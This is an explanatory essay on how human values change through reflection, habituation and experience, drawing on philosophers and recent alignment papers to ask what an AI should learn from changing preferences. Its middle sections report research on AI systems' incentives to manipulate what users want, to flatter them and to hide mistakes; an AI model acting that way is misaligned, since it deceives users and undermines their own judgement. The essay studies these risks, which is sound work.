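Railton can easily accept that people's values may still differ after idealized reflection, because he defines what is good for each person separately. Rawls asked whether reflective equilibrium is unique but did not try to answer. Such differences are a bigger problem for Firth, because on his account an act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it. If one normal observer is squeamish and another is not, they may react differently to the same harmless but disgusting act, and it would be false to call the act either right or wrong. Brandt raised this objection in the 1950s. Firth could reply that being dispassionate removes such differences, but then it is unclear what would make the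 observer react at all.

Coherent extrapolated volition needs the most agreement. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical pattern will develop. This difference is less of a problem than it seems because people can have different goals without conflict, as when Clara and her husband order different sauces. Disagreement is serious when people want different rules for everyone, as they often do when they see an issue in moral terms.

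Yudkowsky replies that a strong, clear wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, inconsistent wish of 60%, because agreement is more than a count of votes. He also thinks the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Wishes that would be hard to explain to people today should carry less weight, especially as reasons for action. For example, if the distant future selves that the AI extrapolates for us would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand now, the AI might stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill the world with them. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he thinks the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

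These rules limit the damage from disagreement, but they don't produce agreement. Yudkowsky considers a case where 80% of people would be selfish even after reflection and would vote to exclude the other 20%. He calls this "a real possibility" and does not want the programmers to rule it out in advance, because they would then be imposing their own values. He suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the outcome and decide whether to switch the AI off. He came to think the rules about agreement were better suited to a later stage than to the starting point.

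No experiment can show whether idealized people would agree. In the panel surveys, most differences between adults lasted for years, but nobody gave those adults full information or decades of discussion. Deep canvassing and philosophy classes show that some moral attitudes shift a little when people hear new stories or arguments. But a small shift towards one side is much less than convergence, and people who start from different feelings of disgust, for example, may have nothing that would lead them to agree.

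### Telling good changes from bad ones

If reflection can change people in several directions, we need a way to tell improvement from damage. Philosophers have proposed several tests, most based on a preference's history or on what the person thinks of it.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* if it formed without the person's awareness in response to what was available. He contrasts this with deliberately learning to want what one can have, as the Stoics recommended. Victor's contentment is adaptive, since he stopped minding the damp because he could not escape it. If he had set out to care less about comfort, the same contentment would have been more clearly his own. Elster's distinction gives no reason to discount Clara's aversion, because the sauce was always available.

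Elster adds that if a person is free to choose otherwise and knows it, necessity cannot be shaping what he wants. Victor has now knowingly turned down a dry flat, so by this condition necessity does not seem to be shaping his preference. But habits formed under necessity can outlast it, so the condition may rule out its influence too soon. We would learn more from what he wanted after a few months in a dry flat, though even that would not be decisive, because he might then be adapting to the new flat.

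In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes desires for things from *second-order* desires, which are desires about one's own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to move him to act, so when he takes it, he acts against the desire he identifies with. Clara's disgust is similar. Victor endorses his contentment, so by this test it is fully his own.

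Second-order desires can also be products of habit or pressure. Victor may approve of his own contentment because wanting more used to be painful. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire does not gain authority merely by being about another desire. Frankfurt answers that at some point a person commits herself decisively to one of her desires, but people can do this for bad reasons.

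Attempts to change sexual orientation make the objection more serious. Many people in those studies disowned their same-sex attractions, often because of their religion. If endorsement decides what someone truly wants, then these people truly wanted to be rid of the attraction, which was foreign to them. Yet the attraction harmed nobody and hardly changed, and the wish to lose it often came from other people's disapproval. Most people in Lefevor's study who had tried to change had since stopped trying. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were carries the same risk, although knowing more and growing up further might remove the wish first.

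A third test is whether people would accept a preference after learning how it arose. In John Christman's version, from the early 1990s, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Clara knows that her aversion came from a coincidence, and rejects it. This test handles her case better than Brandt's, because she can reject the aversion even though it persists. Victor might not mind learning about habituation, or he might be dismayed that he would have got used to almost anything, so the test gives no result for him until we know his reaction.

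If he shrugs, we face the same difficulty as before, because the process produced the person judging it. Christman requires that the judgement itself be free of distorting influences, but we then need to know whether 15 years in a damp flat are a distorting influence. Asking the Victor who had just moved in would not settle this, because earlier selves are not always wiser. He would probably have been horrified to learn that he would one day stop minding, but someone who finds nappies revolting might be equally horrified to learn that she will stop noticing them, and few parents would want their old disgust back.

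L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) helps explain why asking earlier selves can fail. Some experiences teach people what something is like in a way that nothing else could, and also change what they care about most. Having a child may do both. Paul argues that people cannot choose rationally in such cases by imagining how much they would enjoy each outcome, but that they can choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become.

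On Paul's view, Clara faces an ordinary choice, because she remembers enjoying béarnaise and so knows what a cure would restore. So does Victor, if he remembers living somewhere warm and dry. If he had grown up in the damp flat, moving might be a new kind of experience, and neither his present contentment nor the pleasure of people in dry flats would show him what it would be like. Paul does not say that the transformed self is right. Victor could truthfully say he had not known what he was missing if he moved and loved it, but also if he moved and became obsessed with owning an even better flat.

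## What should an AI learn from human values that change, and from those that do not?

An AI usually uses people's choices or ratings to learn what they want. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model* that predicts these judgements, and train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

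A simple reward model gives each option a fixed score and assumes that people usually, but not always, pick the option with the higher score. In the standard Bradley–Terry version,

ln (chance of picking A ÷ chance of picking B) = score of A − score of B

Suppose a man picks fish over steak ten times in January, then steak over fish ten times in June. If a model gives each food one fixed score, the best fit to all 20 choices scores fish and steak equally. A man who tossed a coin at every meal would probably get similar scores. The model can't represent the first man changing his mind, so it treats the change as noise.

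Choices also don't reveal the reasons behind them. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that putting a career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Similarly, Clara, the chef who wishes she could enjoy béarnaise, avoids the sauce as consistently as someone who is content to dislike it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats fixed preferences as a reasonable assumption when people use an AI for a short time. It adds that people who rate a chatbot's answers are mostly judging whether the answers meet a standard, such as following the instructions, rather than saying what they want for themselves. Assuming fixed preferences is riskier for an assistant that serves the same person for years and may affect what that person wants.

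### Moral judgements over two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how steady people's moral judgements are. They asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how much they drank and how long they had waited. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, held over up to two weeks.

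Each session contained 60 choices. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time so that people would not recognise them. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. By a rough calculation, someone who tossed a coin would depart from their more frequent answer 34–38% of the time, so the hardest scenarios produced more than half as much inconsistency as chance would.

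Keswani and colleagues distinguish "legitimate" changes, such as those from reflecting on the cases, from arbitrary ones, such as those caused by tiredness. They think an AI should follow legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones. To see which kind had occurred, they estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature in each session.

About half the participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Another 55 people gave inconsistent answers, although the weights they gave to features stayed fairly steady. The remaining 153 gave inconsistent answers and kept changing their weights, perhaps because they had no settled view or because they were answering carelessly. The choices alone don't show whether people in any of these groups were answering carefully.

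AI models were worse at predicting the people in the last group. When models were trained separately on each person's answers, the error rate for this group was up to 16 percentage points higher than for the most consistent group. But random answers are also hard to predict, so this does not show that anyone's values had changed. Estimates based on 60 choices are also imprecise, and careless answers could make a person's weights appear to shift. Slightly better evidence of real change is that the estimates from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. But the correlation was only −0.12, and growing boredom could produce it.

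The three-interview test that Kiley and Vaisey applied to survey answers could help separate lasting change from passing fluctuation, but it would not separate considered change from arbitrary change. Someone who, to finish the survey sooner, starts looking only at waiting times may keep doing so, while someone who has thought hard about alcoholism may reconsider next week.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that AI developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Reasons would help, but people can make them up afterwards. Knibb and colleagues suspected that people who blamed nausea for their dislikes had done this.

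### When an AI changes what people want

An assistant that learns from its user can also change the user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it might do best by soothing her worries about her health. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

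Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead to new situations, and one reward function that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their model, an action can change the person as well as the situation, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The same outcome can therefore score high under one cognitive state and low under another.

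Suppose Ines spends her evenings reading novels. An AI app could leave her alone, or it could show her short videos every evening. The first evening of videos would change what she values.

| | Value of an evening of A | Value of an evening of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ines now | 10 | 2 |
| Ines after the influence | 2 | 12 |

Over ten evenings, the better policy depends on who judges it.

| Who judges | Leave her reading | Show her videos | Winner |
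|---|---|---|---|
| Her earlier self, for every evening | 100 | 20 | Reading |
| Her later self, for every evening | 20 | 120 | Videos |
| Ines as she is on each evening | 100 | 110 | Videos |

The last row assumes that Ines still has her old values on the first evening of videos, so that evening is worth only 2 to her. The other nine are worth 12 each. The policies tie after five evenings, and from the sixth onwards the app does better by changing her. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that an AI that maximises reward over a long enough period has an incentive to change a person permanently if the person's average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it.

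Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule under which every self the person could become must judge a policy to be at least as good as the AI doing nothing. If Ines would read anyway, showing her videos fails the test, because her earlier self values videos at 20 and reading at 100. If she would otherwise stare at the wall, which both selves value at 0, both policies pass, and the rule does not determine which to choose because each self prefers a different one. If she would watch videos even without the app, her later self vetoes reading. So the rule favors whatever would have happened anyway, whether or not that is good for her.

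In the third row of the table, we also assume that the two selves use the same scale. If we halve the later self's numbers, so that an evening of reading is worth 1 and an evening of videos 6, the total for videos falls from 110 to 56, below the total for reading. Her later self still values an evening of videos six times as much as an evening of reading, so her choices between them might look the same on either scale.

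Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers do not show whether the influence is good either. If A were watching videos and B were playing the cello, the table would be the same, but most people would be much happier about an app that changed Ines.

### Eight definitions of alignment

The rule that every self must approve is one of eight definitions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare. The table applies all eight to Ines over ten evenings, assuming she would read if the app did nothing.

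| Definition | Whose preferences count | Result for Ines | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Videos | Rewards the AI for changing her |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Videos | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Reading | Can hold her to values she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | Reading | Gives up on helping her to develop better values |
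| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Reading | May leave the AI with little to do |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Reading | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to pick it |
| Approval by every self | All those she could have | Reading | Often allows only inaction |

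Under most of these definitions Ines keeps reading, but each gives the wrong result in some other case. For example, judging by a person's initial preferences can still give an AI a reason to change them, though it might seem to remove any. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

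Carroll and colleagues match the definitions to existing systems, with some simplification. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the real-time definition. Chatbots trained on people's ratings are closer to the final definition, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. This gives chatbots an incentive to flatter people or hide mistakes.

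The examples show how each definition can fail, but not how often it would. An AI can also have an incentive to change someone without being able to do it. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot barely moved people's opinions. A chatbot that can only talk is probably more able to change someone's view of a tax than to cure an aversion to béarnaise. If so, the preferences most exposed to its influence are those that argument, stories and information can change, including many moral and political attitudes.

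### Remedies that set standards for the AI

Since no way of combining a person's preferences works in every case, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should instead meet the standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A system that does one job would follow the norms of that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

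Such an assistant would not assume it knows what a person wants. When someone faces a hard choice, it would help them decide without pretending to know the best answer. It would let a person's values grow without manipulating that person, and it would refuse to harm other people. With Ines, it might mention the cello but would not try to get her hooked on videos, even if she would be glad afterwards.

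Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI could sometimes aim at what people would want if they knew more. They object that this does not help when someone's values change but they are no better informed, as when values drift or adapt to an oppressive environment. Their own proposal avoids calculating which self is right, but a good assistant still has to tell growth from manipulation, so it needs some of the tests that philosophers have struggled to provide. An assistant that leaves Victor in his damp flat might be respecting his values or neglecting him.

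They also suggest that an AI would have less incentive to manipulate users if it pursued its current instructions well but had no preference between different series of instructions. It would then gain nothing by persuading the user to ask for something easier. They admit that nobody knows how to build this into large systems.

Edelman and colleagues focus on how an AI represents values. Their "thick models of value" would record why something matters to a person and how it relates to the person's other values. Someone who asks for help with "healthy living", for example, may care about enjoying physical activity rather than about living as long as possible. The models would also separate values from tastes, passing fads and addictions.

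In their main example, a chatbot interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first gave answers such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible." When the chatbot asked what they would pay attention to in such a decision, they mentioned things like whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

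That is encouraging, but people who find a process fair may not still hold the resulting value a month later. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to separate what people want from suggestions they accepted. An interview by chatbot carries the same risk. They also describe their general approach as still mostly theoretical.

AI developers mostly describe the values they want in ordinary language. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character the company wants its Claude models to have. They care less about Claude's ethical theorizing than about its "ethical practice", according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. They hope that Claude, like a decent person, can act well without first settling the hard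 philosophical questions. They also prioritize safety, mainly because they worry that their attempt to give Claude good values will fail.

The emphasis on practice is close to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal of a good assistant. Edelman and colleagues are more sceptical of written principles, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. They argue that an instruction like "be helpful" does not settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. By the same reasoning, an instruction to respect a person's values would not settle whether an AI should follow Alice's wishes from before she asked for fast food or from after.

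### Remedies that govern change itself

Two papers from 2026 address preference change more directly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence what people want, and propose five limits on how it may do so:

- *Inner coherence*: it should not set people's immediate wants against their goals and deeper values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: people should approve of what happened when they look back on it.
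- *Bounded influence*: it should not shift people's preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not make people's factual errors worse.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what people want, the more it should keep their options open.

The limits work better together than separately. After switching to videos, Ines would pass the test of reflective endorsement, because Kanwal and Tran apply it using the person's final preferences, and by then she prefers videos. Bounded influence could still rule out the switch. Her value for reading falls by 8 and her value for videos rises by 10, so any limit below 18 points would block it. But Kanwal and Tran do not say where to set the limit, and one strict enough to keep Ines from videos would also keep her from the cello. They also acknowledge that comparing a person with how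 they would be without the AI works badly when the person's existing preferences involve addiction or violence.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry about the opposite danger, that AI will slow people's change. In their model, a personal assistant keeps a record of its user's values and pulls the user back towards it. Meanwhile, circumstances change, and so do the values that would suit them. If this change is steady, their equations imply that the user lags behind by

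lag with the assistant = lag without it × (1 + α ÷ λ)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls and λ is how quickly it updates its record. At the default values, both 0.1, the lag is twice as long as it would be without the assistant. Raising α to 0.4 makes it five times as long, while raising λ to 0.4 instead makes it only 25% longer than without the assistant. The user may not notice the added lag, because people in the model stop using an assistant when it disagrees with them, and the two can agree while both are out of date.

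This is a model, not evidence about people. It assumes that at any time some set of values suits the circumstances best, and it counts adapting to them as success. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not making an ethical claim, and that resisting social pressure can be a moral duty. Without that caution, the model would seem to favour Victor's contentment over his complaints, because contentment is better suited to living in a damp flat.

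The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Kanwal and Tran measure influence as any difference from the baseline, so keeping someone from making a change they would otherwise have made would also count against an assistant's allowance. But both papers still need an account of which changes are good.

### What the human evidence adds

The experiments on food, fear, disgust and moral attitudes suggest four constraints on any method that learns from people's values. The constraints are inferences from research on people, not findings about AI systems.

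A preference can persist without the person endorsing it. Many people with phobias would like to be rid of them, just as Clara would like to be rid of her disgust. An AI that treated someone's most consistent choices as the best guide to their values would rank a phobia of spiders above most political opinions. It would be safer to ask people which of their preferences they would rather not have.

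What people say about their own preferences can be less reliable than what they do. For example, an AI that simply believed people who disowned their same-sex attractions might have helped them fight those attractions. This is a good reason not to let endorsement alone determine what someone values, but it does not make persistence a better test. An AI could record both what people do and what they say about it, and treat a conflict between them as an open question.

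Habituation alone can change someone's preferences, so a change is not necessarily a correction. According to Keswani and colleagues, some training methods give extra weight to a person's latest choices. That makes sense if the person has learned something, but it would also count Victor's growing indifference to the damp as an improvement in his judgement.

One objection is that people have usually seen more by the time they change their minds, and that an assistant that doubted every change would be insufferable and cause the kind of lag that Tomašev and colleagues describe. The objection is right about everyday requests, but an AI can act on a new preference without treating it as proof that the old one was wrong. If Ines asks for a video tonight, the assistant can show her one without concluding that her earlier taste for novels was a mistake, or that it would have been entitled to change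 that taste.

A forecast of what someone would want on reflection has to specify what they would experience as well as what they would know, because some preferences respond more to tasting, touching or months of practice than to facts. It should include which experiences they would have, in what order and for how long. It should also include where and when they would be asked, since the result can depend on the setting.

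Whoever chooses the experiences may also be choosing the result. Six months of cello lessons and six months of videos would produce different people, and calling either one "reflection" would not make it neutral. Forecasting only the effects of learning facts is also a choice, since it favours the preferences that facts can change and leaves the others as they are. A designer could instead forecast the results of several reasonable sets of experiences and have the AI act only where they agree. Like the rule that every self must approve, this might often leave the AI with nothing to do.

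Finally, an aversion that someone disowns should still affect how others treat them. Expecting a patient to be calm about spiders after treatment is no reason to surprise her with one now. An AI needs to know what people would want to want, but like Railton's adviser, it also has to take their current aversions into account.

But accommodating an aversion can help preserve it. An assistant that removed béarnaise from every menu without telling Clara could keep her disgusted by it for life, against her wishes. The assistant could instead leave the sauce out by default, tell her about any promising treatment, and let her decide whether losing the aversion is worth the unpleasantness of treatment.
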